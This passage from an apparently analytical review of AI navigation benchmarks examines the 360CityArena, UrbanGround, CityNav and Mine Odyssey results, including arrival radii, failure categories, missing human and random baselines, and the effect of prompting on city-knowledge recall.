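A radius of 10 metres is strict, and a model might fail for stopping across the street from the right shop. To test whether this affected the ranking of the models, Watanabe and colleagues rescored the results with radii between 0.75 and 1.5 times the standard value. The ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, never fell below 0.89. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six would lower it to 0.87, so the order must have stayed the same apart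 from ties.

In map navigation, scores changed by no more than 2 points between 15 and 25 metres. One task is worth 4 points, so no individual model can have gained or lost a task.

With a 30-metre arrival radius, the students still led the best model by more than 36 points. It isn't clear whether this figure is an average or the smallest gap on any one task. Under the standard rule, their lead averages 66 points over the four tasks with an arrival radius. If that average fell to just over 36, near misses account for much of the gap. If 36 is the smallest gap on any task, the wider radius may have made little difference, because the gap in search by name is already 36 points at 10 metres.

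Either way, the check rules out that the models found the right places and lost only because the radius was strict. A 30-metre circle covers nine times the area of a 10-metre one and should include an agent that stops a few shops short. This is firmer evidence than CitySeeker's radius test, which had no human scores at other distances.

### Searching with a name or a photograph

Both landmark searches use the same 25 places and settings. GPT-5 found 4 of them by name and 12 by photograph, while the students found 16 by name and 23 by photograph.

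Watanabe and colleagues conclude that images can make the search easier. That seems right for GPT-5, but the evidence for models in general is weak. With photographs, Claude found three more places, Gemini two more and Qwen one more. The smaller InternVL model found the same number with and without photographs, and the larger one dropped from four to none with them. Excluding GPT-5, photographs raise the average share of places found only from 16.8% to 18.4%.

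The students' improvement could have another cause. A student who looked for a shop by name and later got its photograph might remember where it was. Watanabe and colleagues don't report the order of the tasks or whether different students did the two versions.

### Removing the agent's location

In another experiment, Watanabe and colleagues took away GPT-5's information about its own location and repeated all the tasks except localization:

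| GPT-5 | With location | Without location |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark search by name | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Landmark search by image | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| Map navigation | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Vision-language navigation | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Object count | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Relational spatial reasoning | 32.0% | 48.0% |

Excluding counting tasks, GPT-5 solved 26 of 125 tasks when given its location and 32 without it. The six-task difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the information did harm. But the information didn't produce the large improvement that a live position marker would give most people in an unfamiliar district.

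Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble matching the map to what it sees. In CitySeeker, scores fell when models received a map with the route on it, which fits this explanation. Neither experiment tested people both with and without the extra information, so neither shows how much that information ought to help.

### What went wrong, and the search for Jonathan's

To find out why agents failed, Watanabe and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash examine the views, maps and written thoughts from failed episodes of three models and suggest a cause. People then verified the label and chose one main cause from five:

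- Action: overshooting the goal, choosing the wrong action or answering too early.
- Grounding: losing track of position or direction.
- Perception: failing to recognise an object.
- Exploration: standing still or going in loops.
- Planning: missing part of the instructions.

GPT-5 failed 57 of the 75 localization and landmark search tasks. Exploration errors, in which it got stuck or went in loops, accounted for 55% of those failures (about 31 tasks), while action errors accounted for only 12%. Action errors were the main problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger InternVL model, at around 40% of failures. Perception errors were more common in counting and relational tasks, where they accounted for 38% of Gemini's failures.

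Watanabe and colleagues interpret the action failures as a weakness in low-level control, but the category also includes answering too early, which may happen because the model misidentified the destination, even if it had no trouble with the controls. They also caution that action and exploration failures partly reflect how the prompts and software turn a model's decisions into movement, so better software might raise the scores without a better model.

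GPT-5's search for Jonathan's, a restaurant, is an example of an agent getting stuck. When given only the name, the agent passes a shop called Hotto Motto at step 7 and guesses that Jonathan's is on the floor above. It looks up, doesn't find it, and spends the next 30 steps tilting the camera up and down on the same spot. It looks right briefly at around step 40, then goes back to tilting up and down until it runs out of steps. The rule against repeating one action 20 times doesn't stop it, presumably because it alternates between two.

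When given the photograph, the agent also sees Hotto Motto, but walks past it at step 5. The photograph shows a corner building with blue and white vertical stripes and a red sign, so the agent heads for the large intersection. It spots the stripes at step 16 and arrives at step 29.

The guess about the upper floor was reasonable, since restaurants in dense Japanese shopping districts are often upstairs. GPT-5 failed the episode because it held on to the guess for some 40 steps after its first look had failed to confirm it. Its notes may have made this worse, because the prompt has the model copy earlier notes forward to avoid losing information. A wrong guess written down at step 8 could have reappeared at every later step.

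Watanabe and colleagues chose this example from the cases where the name failed and the photograph worked, so it doesn't show how often agents get stuck this way.

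## UrbanGround: from a visible destination to a route across Hong Kong

In CitySeeker and 360CityArena, the software moves agents along fixed links, but UrbanGround's agents have to walk, so they can get stuck or end up on a road when they needed the footbridge above it. Ju and colleagues also tested newer models than those tested in the other two benchmarks: GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 11 others from 2026.

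The best model reached 81.3% of the destinations visible from the starting point. When destinations were several streets away, no model reached more than 5.0% of them.

### How the agent gets around

The simulator uses a textured 3D surface, which the agents see and collide with, and a 3D line map of Hong Kong's walking connections, published by the government's Lands Department. Height matters because Hong Kong is dense and steep, and its walking routes often switch between street level and raised passages. An agent that heads straight for its destination can easily reach a dead end.

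At each step, the model receives the current view, the task and a text record of its earlier steps. It responds with an observation, a reason and one action. On the street, it can walk or sprint in one of four directions for up to two seconds, turn its head, jump or open the map. With the map open, it can pan, zoom, rotate the view or select a point. The public software also has commands for automatic navigation and teleporting, but the evaluation rejects them.

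The budget of 150 steps allows at most 300 seconds of movement. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, that would be 420 metres, though the simulated body may move at a different speed. Using the map reduces this distance, since opening it, zooming once and closing it takes three steps. Time spent thinking doesn't count against the budget, because the simulation pauses until the model answers.

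On tasks with one labelled destination, the agent succeeds if it finishes within 15 metres of it. According to the model's prompt, navigation "ends automatically on arrival". If the software works that way, the agent doesn't have to recognise that it has arrived, a looser rule than the one the 2018 working group recommended. Ju and colleagues don't mention this when they describe how episodes end, so it isn't clear which rule applied.

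### Thirteen tasks in five levels

| Level | Task | Episodes (inferred) | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local questions | Visual recognition | 80 | 75.0–93.8% |
| | Orientation | 60 | 23.3–58.3% |
| | Active exploration | 80 | 46.3–82.5% |
| 2. Explicit instructions | Short navigation | 80 | 15.0–81.3% |
| | Long navigation | 80 | 0–5.0% |
| | Turn-by-turn instructions | 50 | 6.0–42.0% |
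| | Restricted routes | 30 | 0–6.7% |
| 3. Implicit instructions | Place search | 60 | 8.3–36.7% |
| | Intent inference | 60 | 3.3–15.0% |
| 4. Several destinations | Appointments with deadlines | 60 | 0–3.3% |
| | Multi-stop routes | 60 | 0–3.3% |
| 5. Changing city | Road closure | 30 | 0–3.3% |
| | Moving pedestrians | 80 | 0–3.8% |

The episode counts can be worked out from the gaps between the published percentages, and they add up to 810, the total Ju and colleagues report.

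All 12 models recognise their surroundings fairly well, but some have little or no sense of direction. Guessing on the 60 four-option orientation questions would usually give a score between 14% and 36%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro (23.3%), GPT-5.4 (31.7%) and GPT-5.2 (33.3%) all fall in that range. The models' scores differ more on active exploration, in which the agent has to look for evidence outside its initial view, than on recognition.

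In short navigation, the agent can see the destination from the start, but in long navigation the destination is usually visible only on the map. Ju and colleagues sorted the short routes into four groups by straight-line distance. Success generally fell with distance, so the decline begins well before the destination is several streets away.

Place search instructions name a category of place, while intent inference instructions describe an everyday goal, and the model must work out what kind of place would serve it. The 12 models averaged 24% success on place search and 11% on intent inference. Ju and colleagues note that routes with an inferred destination are about as long as those in short navigation, and they attribute the lower scores to the models not reliably understanding and following instructions.

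There are at least two other possible reasons. The agent can't see its destination from the start in these tasks, so it has to search as well as infer. And although the prompt for intent inference asks for any suitable place nearby, the score depends on one place that the annotators marked. An agent that needs a pharmacy and walks to a different pharmacy fails. Place search asks for "a valid instance" of the category, so it may accept alternatives. If it does, part of the drop from 24% to 11% comes from a stricter rule and not from harder inference. (CitySeeker applied one rule to both kinds of request, and its abstract needs were not especially hard for models.)

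The appointments task has conflicting instructions. The model must plan to spend some minutes at each place but also move on immediately after arriving. This probably had little effect on the scores, because few agents got far when given several destinations. On multi-stop routes, which have no deadlines and can be completed in any order, the models reached only 6.8% to 20.7% of their destinations on average.

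### Better answers without better navigation

| | Local questions | Short navigation | All eight tasks in levels 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-5 | 79.1% | 48.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 78.6% | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 77.7% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 76.4% | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 70.5% | 75.0% | 22.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 64.1% | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 75.0% | 20.8% |
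| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.2% | 81.3% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.2% | 50.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.0% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 53.2% | 31.3% | 9.2% |

The correlation between the first two columns is only about 0.26, so a model's score on the questions is a poor guide to how well it will walk. With 12 models, the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive, so we can't conclude that the two abilities are unrelated.

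Claude Opus 5, for example, did better than its predecessor Opus 4.6 on all three kinds of question, by 6 to 12 points, but in short navigation it reached 39 of 80 destinations, while Opus 4.6 reached 60. The 26-point difference is well outside the margin of error of about 15 points. It also persisted when Ju and colleagues repeated the routes at dusk, at night, under cloud and in rain. Across the five conditions, Opus 5 scored between 41% and 51% and Opus 4.6 between 65% and 75%, so one unlucky run can't explain the difference.

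The older model's advantage comes almost entirely from short navigation. On the other seven tasks in levels 2 to 4, Opus 5 succeeded in 47 of 400 episodes and Opus 4.6 in 50. Short navigation has a large effect on the overall ranking because it makes up a sixth of the episodes in these levels but produces more than half of all successes.

Success at one of the two abilities doesn't guarantee success at the other, partly because an agent can answer a question from a distance. GPT-5.5 had to name the bank next to Beijing Tong Ren Tang, a pharmacy. It found the pharmacy, crossed the road where there was no registered crossing to get a closer look, and answered Bank of East Asia. Its final position didn't matter. In short navigation, by contrast, the agent can already see the destination, so it mostly has to judge distances, get round obstacles and keep going.

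The tests in poor light support this. At dusk, all 12 models answered fewer questions correctly, and their average accuracy fell from 66% to 57%. Success at short navigation fell only from 47% to 44%. If difficulty seeing were the main obstacle to reaching a visible destination, dusk should have reduced navigation success about as much as it reduced accuracy on the questions.

Ju and colleagues suggest that small differences in how well models recover from mistakes add up over an episode, since every action changes what the agent sees next. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5 recovers worse than Opus 4.6. Opus 5 might more often stop just outside the 15-metre radius, use up steps on the map or get stuck, and separate counts of these failures for each model would help to tell which. The amount of reasoning each model did may also matter, but Ju and colleagues don't specify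 it in their description of the setup.

### Progress that does not last

The 12 models reached the destination in only 12 of 960 attempts at long navigation, so Ju and colleagues also looked at how far the models got. In more than half of the attempts, the model finished closer to the destination than it started.

GPT-5.5 ended closer to the goal than it started in 46 of 80 episodes, or 57.5%, but this is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. An agent that picked a random direction and walked straight would end up closer a little less than half the time, and with so few episodes, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 47% to 68%.

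For GPT-5.5, Ju and colleagues also rescored each episode as if the agent had stopped at its closest recorded point. This applies the idea behind oracle success to the distance as well as to arrival:

| GPT-5.5, long navigation | Success | Closer than at the start | At least 20% closer | Average distance left, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent ended | 0% | 57.5% | 34.6% | 98.9% |
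| At its closest point | 0% | 98.7% | 67.9% | 67.3% |

(All the distance figures except the 57.5% appear to come from 78 of the 80 episodes.)

Success stays at 0% because GPT-5.5 was never within 15 metres of the goal at any recorded point. It therefore did not fail by walking past the destination or by not recognising it on arrival. If episodes do end automatically on arrival, the rescoring could not have added any successes, because an agent that got close enough would already have succeeded.

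The 98.7% figure means very little, because a single step in the right direction is enough to count. The 20% threshold is more informative. An agent walking straight in a random direction would get 20% closer only if it headed within about 53 degrees of the goal, which is true of 30% of directions. GPT-5.5 got 20% closer at some point in 68% of episodes. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 had more than one chance to find a good direction, but it probably sets off the right way more often than chance.

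By the end, only 35% of GPT-5.5's episodes were still at least 20% closer to the destination than at the start, little better than the 30% for a random direction. In a third of all episodes, it made substantial progress and then lost it. The average distance left was almost the same as at the start, so the episodes that ended farther away must have cancelled out nearly all the progress in the others.

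Ju and colleagues sort GPT-5.5's failed runs into four groups. In the first, the agent chose to stop outside the arrival radius. In the second, it never got 20% closer to the destination. In the third, it got at least 20% closer but then lost that progress, and in the fourth, it kept the progress but ran out of steps. Lost progress is the most prominent pattern. They see this as a sign that the model loses its overall sense of direction, forgets spatial information and recovers poorly from wrong turns. However, any of these weaknesses could make a run end the same way, so the groups don't show which one caused a failure.

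### A footbridge and a blocked crossing

Ju and colleagues describe two of GPT-5.5's long routes in detail. On one, a hedge blocks the way straight ahead. The agent identifies the official ramp, follows it onto a complicated footbridge over a road interchange, and continues steadily towards the goal. It doesn't finish the route, but it correctly chooses the ramp as the way forward, even though the ramp may not point at the destination.

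On the other route, the agent estimates the direction of the goal and tries to cross the road toward it, but an obstacle in the middle of the road stops it. It keeps choosing to move forward and never looks for another way across.

GPT-5.5 made both decisions, so it can evidently find an indirect route at least sometimes. The hedge blocked it before it had committed to a plan, while the obstacle stopped it partway through one. That may be why it adapted in one case and not the other, though two chosen examples can't establish this.

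Straight-line distance to the goal is a poor way to compare the two attempts while they are under way. An agent stuck halfway across a road has moved closer to a goal on the far side, while an agent on a ramp may have to move away from the goal before crossing the bridge. If both ran out of steps at that point, the stuck agent would get more credit for progress.

The progress measure also uses horizontal distance, so an agent on a footbridge directly above the right street appears to have almost arrived, even if the nearest stairs are far away. Distance along the pedestrian network would solve both problems, and Ju and colleagues already have the map needed to calculate it.

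### Newer models in Minecraft

Ju and colleagues have released the simulator, tasks and evaluation code, but nobody seems to have published UrbanGround scores for later models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 180 tasks in Minecraft reconstructions of 30 real places, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. The agent has to visit between 2 and 12 named destinations in order, finding its own way through streets, doors and stairs.

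GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. Claude Opus 5 completed between 35.0% and 50.6%, depending on how much reasoning effort Cao and colleagues allowed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 26.7%.

The last two models were also tested in UrbanGround, where Opus 5 completed 3.3% of the multi-stop routes and Gemini-3.8-Flash none. Cao and colleagues' test was clearly easier for them, so Astra's 85.6% can't be used as an estimate of its score in Hong Kong. Agents in that test get 500 steps instead of 150, can write scripts that carry out many movements in one step, and see a marker once they are within 32 blocks of a destination. But the newest models' large gains over Opus 5 suggest that they would do better in UrbanGround too, and its near-zero scores on long routes may already be out of date.

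Newer models also seem better at getting unstuck, which GPT-5.5 failed to do at the blocked crossing. Cao and colleagues counted how often an agent stayed within one block of the same spot for ten or more turns in a row. Such stays took up 2.7% of Astra's turns but 51.7% of Gemini's, and Gemini often kept checking the map without moving. In the reconstructed White House, Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash entered through the same doorway and both had to get around a blocked passage. Astra looked around, went back and found a way round in 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek kept returning to the same rooms for 142.7 minutes until it ran out of steps.

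One weakness resembles the result of CitySeeker's map experiment. When Cao and colleagues painted the planned route on the ground as a green trail with arrows, DeepSeek completed five fewer tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash completed the same number. A loss of five tasks could be chance, but a visible trail should have produced a clear gain. The team tested only these two weaker models, so the result doesn't show whether Astra would follow the trail.

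### Pavements, closures and collisions

An agent that reaches its destination by running across a motorway has not navigated well, so Ju and colleagues also measure how agents behave on the way. Pedestrian-network adherence is the share of action time after which the agent is on a registered walking route:

adherence = Σ τᵢ · nᵢ / Σ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the duration of action i, and nᵢ is 1 if the agent is on the network when the action ends and 0 otherwise.

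Suppose one agent starts on a pavement and walks into a railing for 150 steps of two seconds each, without ever moving. Its adherence is 100%. Another agent reaches its destination after walking for 200 seconds, but its adherence is 90% because it spends 20 of those seconds on a shortcut off the network. The first agent scores higher because adherence measures the share of time spent on the network, not progress toward the destination.

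In the published scores, adherence is a poor indicator of success. Gemini-3.6-Flash had the highest adherence in the full results for long navigation (99.4%) but reached none of its destinations, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest (93.7%) and reached three. Adherence is useful for comparing agents that arrive, but agents arrived in only 12 of 960 attempts, which left very little to compare.

Adherence was lower on the local questions, at 63% to 70% for visual recognition. Ju and colleagues conclude that agents leave the pavement to answer more quickly. GPT-5.5 did this on its way to the bank, but shortcuts may not explain the whole pattern. All 12 models have similar adherence on recognition questions, where the prompt encourages them to turn the camera and move only a little. Adherence rises to 91% to 94% on active exploration, which requires more walking. We would expect this if roughly a third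 of the recognition questions started at a spot off the registered network and the agents mostly stayed there. Checking adherence at the starting points would show whether this is the reason.

For the changing city, there are two further measures:

| | Adherence, closure task | Respected the closure | Adherence among pedestrians | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 98.4% | 20.0% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
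| Claude-Opus-5 | 93.6% | 46.7% | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 95.1% | 40.0% | 90.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.4% | 16.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 93.5% | 10.0% | 95.0% | 76.3% |

These five models include the highest and lowest values for both closures and collisions.

In the closure task, a notice appears partway through the episode and lists road segments that have just closed. The model should open the map, find those segments and plan a way round them. It fails immediately if it crosses one after the notice. The 12 models respected the closure in only 79 of 360 episodes, and also reached the destination in just two of those. Opus 5 respected it most often, in 14 of its 30 episodes, but never reached the destination.

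This could reflect poor map reading rather than disregard for a clear order. The closed segment appears on the map, and the prompt includes a warning that crossing the line triggers no automatic alert. A model that can't match the map to the street may therefore cross by mistake. Closure compliance also has the same flaw as adherence, since an agent that stops moving when the notice arrives counts as fully compliant.

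The collision rate seems to be the share of episodes in which the agent touches at least one pedestrian, because every published value corresponds to a whole number of episodes out of 80. It is high for every model, from 76.3% to 90.0%. But one light contact in five minutes counts the same as colliding with people throughout, and an agent that walks more has more chances to hit someone. The agent may also be unable to react when a person steps in front of it during a two-second movement. Collisions per minute of walking would be a better measure, especially if the same rate were reported for people using the same controls.

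The pedestrian task adds crowds to routes from the long navigation task. The 12 models reached the destination 8 times in 960 attempts with crowds and 12 times without them. Scores were already so low without crowds that they had almost no room to fall, so the small difference doesn't show that crowds have little effect on navigation.

### What the human testers show

Human testers completed all 810 tasks from the same starting points as the models, with the same tools and 150-step limit. After a second round of checks, the team corrected any problems before including a task. Ju and colleagues reasonably conclude that impossible tasks can't explain the models' failures.

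This check shows that a person can complete each task, but it doesn't establish a 100% success rate for people seeing the tasks for the first time. The testers were the annotators who built and checked the tasks, so they may have known where the destination was before they set off. The benchmark also included only tasks that the testers had completed.

The difference can be large. 360CityArena's annotators also confirmed that every task was solvable, but the five students who then attempted the tasks averaged 77.3%, even though they knew the district. People new to UrbanGround's controls might do even worse on its harder routes.

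The missing human score hardly affects the conclusion that people do better at long navigation, since even a human score of 30% would be far above the best model's 5.0%. It matters more on tasks where models do well, because GPT-5.6-Luna's 81.3% in short navigation and Gemini-3.6-Flash's 93.8% on visual recognition could each be well below human performance or close to it.

Ju and colleagues don't report a floor baseline for navigation either, though they give the 25% guessing rate for the questions. The floor for long navigation is presumably close to zero. In short navigation the destination is nearby, and if episodes end automatically on arrival, an agent could succeed by wandering within 15 metres of it. GPT-5.4's 15.0% might be little better than random wandering would achieve. Testing a random walker and an agent that heads straight for the destination would show how much of the range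 from 15.0% to 81.3% requires any understanding of the street.

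## CityNav: reaching a landmark from memory of a city, without a map

Unlike UrbanGround's agents, which can open a map, CityNav's agents get only street pictures and the name of a landmark, so the model has to know the city well enough to work out a route. Dalal and colleagues, who presented the benchmark at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, call this "sparsely grounded" navigation.

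Without special prompting, GPT-4.1 reached the landmark in 15% of New York episodes. Its success rate rose to 92% when it kept notes and had to write down the landmark's location, its own location and a walking route before each choice. It was given no new information about New York, so it probably already knew the city but made poor use of that knowledge. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the other three cities.

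*CityNav* (2025), by Lee, Miyanishi and colleagues, is an unrelated dataset with the same name. Its task is to fly simulated drones over 3D scans of Cambridge and Birmingham to find objects from written descriptions. "CityNav" here always means the street-level benchmark.

### From Ninth Avenue to Grand Central

In one printed example, the agent stands at Ninth Avenue and West 57th Street in New York and has to reach Grand Central Terminal. It receives one picture of each of the four streets, labelled with a compass heading. To get there, it has to:

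1. Work out where it is from signs and buildings.
2. Recall that Grand Central is at 42nd Street and Park Avenue.
3. Conclude that it should go 15 streets south and six avenues east.
4. Choose the picture that faces south or east.

The software then moves the agent to the next intersection, where the process repeats. CityNav therefore doesn't test obstacle avoidance, which Ju and colleagues found very difficult for models over a few blocks.

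To decide which way to turn at Ninth Avenue, a model needs facts about New York, not just the general knowledge that big stations tend to be central. It may have learned those facts from maps, guidebooks and other text in its training data.

### Arriving without having to stop

CityNav has 100 start-destination pairs in each of New York, Tokyo, Vienna and São Paulo. Some destinations are as large as a park, so the researchers drew a boundary around each one by hand. An episode succeeds as soon as the agent reaches the boundary. The agent has no stop action and never has to recognise that it has arrived.

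The agent fails if it hasn't arrived after 150 decisions. This limit is much tighter in some cities than in others, because the average route has 44 decision points in New York, 55 in São Paulo, 60 in Vienna and 80 in Tokyo. (New York therefore falls short of the "50+" that the paper advertises.)

Besides success and SPL, Dalal and colleagues report decision accuracy, the share of choices that shorten the remaining walking distance. This measure helps to show how much the limit matters. Suppose every choice brings the agent either one decision point closer to the destination or one farther away. To finish a route with D decision points in time, the agent then has to get at least this share of its choices right:

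minimum decision accuracy = (150 + D) / 300

To usually reach the landmark before running out of decisions on an average route, an agent must choose correctly 65% of the time in New York, 68% in São Paulo, 70% in Vienna and 77% in Tokyo. An agent that chose correctly 72% of the time would usually reach the landmark in New York but run out of decisions in Tokyo, even if it knew both cities equally well.

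The SPL figures need some caution. SPL can't be higher than the success rate, but for models without special prompting it is higher in 7 of the 24 combinations of model and city. In Vienna, for example, GPT-4.1 has a success rate of 2% (0.02) and an SPL of 0.037. The two metrics may come from different runs, or the calculation may differ from the published formula.

### Results by city

AgentNav is the name that Dalal and colleagues give to an agent with their full set of prompts and notes. Each cell shows the success rate without it, then with it:

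| | New York | Tokyo | Vienna | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% → 94% | 10% → 30% | 11% → 56% | 7% → 29% |
| o3 | 48% → 95% | 7% → 27% | 9% → 38% | 6% → 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% → 92% | 5% → 17% | 2% → 32% | 5% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 13% → 88% | 4% → 14% | 4% → 26% | 3% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% → 73% | 8% → 17% | 1% → 17% | 5% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 7% → 32% | 2% → 12% | 0% → 12% | 2% → 9% |

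Every model improved in every city, but New York was the only city where most of them became reliable. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may contain more information about the other three cities.

With 100 episodes per cell, the margin of error is up to 10 points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger because routes share destinations. The paper shows two sample routes for each city. Both Vienna routes lead to the Belvedere Palace, and both São Paulo routes lead to the Ponte Estaiada, a bridge. A model that can locate the Belvedere has an advantage on every route that ends there, so a city's score may depend on a few landmarks.

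### What the missing baselines leave open

CityNav has no human baseline, so it can't show how far models are from human performance. GPT-5's 94% in New York might be worse than a resident's score and better than a first-time visitor's.

Readers also can't tell how much of the difference between cities comes from the models' knowledge. In Tokyo, the tight limit, short sightlines and narrow alleys could lower the scores too. If Tokyo residents reached almost every landmark under the same rules, the streets and the limit would be a poor explanation for the models' low scores. Results from visitors would show how well people can navigate with only signs and a compass.

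CityNav has no random-agent baseline either, but the success rate of an agent that chooses at random must be close to zero. Decision points in New York are about 41 metres apart on average, so after 150 random moves an agent would typically be about 500 metres from its starting point. The average route is 1.8 kilometres long. The closest published figure comes from *Perceive, Reflect, and Plan* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), where a random policy reached 0% to 2% of its goals on routes averaging 1.5 kilometres.

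Chance therefore can't explain GPT-5's 54% success rate in New York. But the rates of 2% or 5% in the other cities are too close to chance to show that a model knows the streets. An agent could also beat a random walker without knowing the city, by walking steadily and avoiding streets it has already tried.

Random guessing produces a much higher score on decision accuracy. At a crossing of four streets, a guess is right half the time if two of them lead closer to the destination, and a quarter of the time if only one does. GPT-4.1's decision accuracy of 42% in New York without AgentNav could be no better than guessing.

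### Writing the directions before taking a step

Verbalization of Path is the part of AgentNav that draws on the model's knowledge of the city. It instructs the model to write the exact location of the destination, its own estimated location, and walking directions from there to the destination before choosing a street.

On the way to One World Trade Center, for instance, the agent reads the name of an old bank carved on a building and concludes that it is at Broadway and Canal Street. It plans to walk south on Broadway and turn right at Vesey Street. It lists the streets it will cross in the correct order, leaving out only a few. The agent picks the picture that faces south and saves the plan in its notes.

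AgentNav also includes three kinds of memory, which Dalal and colleagues added one at a time before the new instructions. Each row of this table keeps everything from the rows above it:

| GPT-4.1 in New York | Success | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 15% | 42% |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 23% | 47% |
| A list of its past choices | 29% | 56% |
| A record of earlier visits to the same intersection | 35% | 57% |
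| Writing the destination's location | 66% | 63% |
| Writing its own location and walking directions | 92% | 75% |

Memory accounts for 20 points of the 77-point gain, and Verbalization of Path for the other 57. These shares might change if the researchers added the two parts in another order. A walking plan is probably less useful to an agent that can't save it, so Verbalization of Path might add much less without memory. The researchers ran this test only in New York and only with GPT-4.1.

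AgentNav also makes a separate call to the model at every third decision to estimate its position. Dalal and colleagues say that splitting the work this way improves performance, but they don't report by how much or which row of the table first includes it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model processing the images an extra time.

### Other prompts and PReP

The team also compared AgentNav with established methods, all using GPT-4.1:

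| | New York | Tokyo | Vienna | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 15% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 21% | 9% | 4% | 7% |
| Self-reflection | 16% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| Self-reflection by GPT-5 | 22% | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| GEPA | 37% | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| PReP | 39% | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| AgentNav | 92% | 17% | 32% | 22% |

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step before it answers. In self-reflection, either the model or GPT-5 reviews and revises the model's first answer. GEPA improves a prompt automatically by having a model reflect on how earlier versions performed.

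Dalal and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to draw out what the model knows. The results support this in New York and Vienna, where AgentNav far outperforms them. In Tokyo, its 7-point lead over GEPA is within the margin of error, about 9 points. In São Paulo, it ties with PReP, whose SPL is about twice as high (0.157 against 0.080).

GEPA is also an odd method to include in a test of city knowledge, because its printed prompt tells the model not to depend on "any hardcoded city, neighborhood, or path knowledge". The prompt instead recommends general clues, such as that major stations are usually central and that art museums are often near parks. GEPA's scores are therefore more useful as a rough measure of what an agent can do with general common sense about cities, a compass and sensible searching. The measure is rough because the model may still use what it knows about a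 city despite the rule.

PReP, the system from *Perceive, Reflect, and Plan*, was at a disadvantage too. Zeng and colleagues designed it for tasks that describe the goal's position relative to landmarks, such as 300 metres north-east of a certain skyscraper, and they trained a vision model to recognise those landmarks and estimate their distance. On their own New York tasks, PReP succeeded 47% of the time with the trained vision model and 18% with an untrained one. CityNav tasks don't include such a description, and the CityNav paper doesn't explain how its team adapted PReP, so PReP's CityNav scores are weak evidence about the original system.

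Dalal and colleagues also wrote seven elaborate prompts, using techniques such as confidence scores, elimination of bad options and self-criticism. These scored between 19% and 30% in New York. At least three of them gave the model an estimate of its position, down to the street corner, so knowing where it was evidently wasn't enough for it to navigate reliably.

### Did the models already know the way?

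In New York, there is strong evidence that the agents used the model's own knowledge of the city. Once the agent had its memory component, asking it to write the destination's location raised success from 35% to 66%. Verbalization of Path doesn't give the model a map, a search engine or any facts about the city, so that location had to come from the model itself. Chain-of-thought also gave the model room to think, but it raised success by only 6 points over the plain prompt.

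Without AgentNav, GPT-5 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were far ahead of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With it, all four scored between 88% and 95%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably had enough information about New York from the start, but were worse than GPT-5 and o3 at recalling it without being asked.

It is less clear how detailed this knowledge is. Dalal and colleagues call it a city-scale "cognitive map", but most of Manhattan has numbered streets, so an agent that knows one address, reads one street sign and has a compass can work out the direction by arithmetic. The plan for One World Trade Center shows that the model can also recall named streets, but it is a single example chosen by the researchers. Separate scores for routes inside and outside the numbered grid would show how much the models depend on the numbering.

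Vienna provides the best evidence outside New York. It has no numbered grid, and GPT-4.1 reached a 32% success rate with AgentNav, while no other method exceeded 5%. GPT-5 reached 56%, but its successful routes were not very direct. Dividing its SPL by its success rate gives 0.40, compared with 0.76 in New York. This would fit an agent that knows roughly where the landmark is but has to search for the way.

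In São Paulo, most of GPT-4.1's gain may come from better searching rather than knowledge of the city. It improved from 5% to 17% with GEPA's prompt, which included an instruction not to use such knowledge, and the further 5 points with AgentNav are within the margin of error.

A prompt also can't bring out knowledge that a model doesn't have. Moratz, Daute and colleagues (2025), in *Bilateral Spatial Reasoning about Street Networks*, asked GPT-4o for walking directions from the main station in Münster, a German city, to a nearby street called Hafenweg. The directions began with a street that doesn't exist in Münster, then led towards the city centre, which is the wrong way. With AgentNav, the same model reached 88% of its destinations in New York. One question about Münster isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows that a model can write confident directions for a city it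 doesn't know. Such directions could even make navigation worse in CityNav, where agents sometimes stuck to their first plan despite new evidence.

The failures in Tokyo, Vienna and São Paulo could therefore have several causes, and the success rates alone don't show which. At each intersection, AgentNav writes down estimates of the landmark's location and its own, along with a plan for getting there. Checking these statements against a real map would show whether an agent that failed had misplaced the landmark, misjudged its own position, or not followed a good plan. Dalal and colleagues don't report how often the statements were correct.

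## Urban airspace navigation: the same comparison for drones

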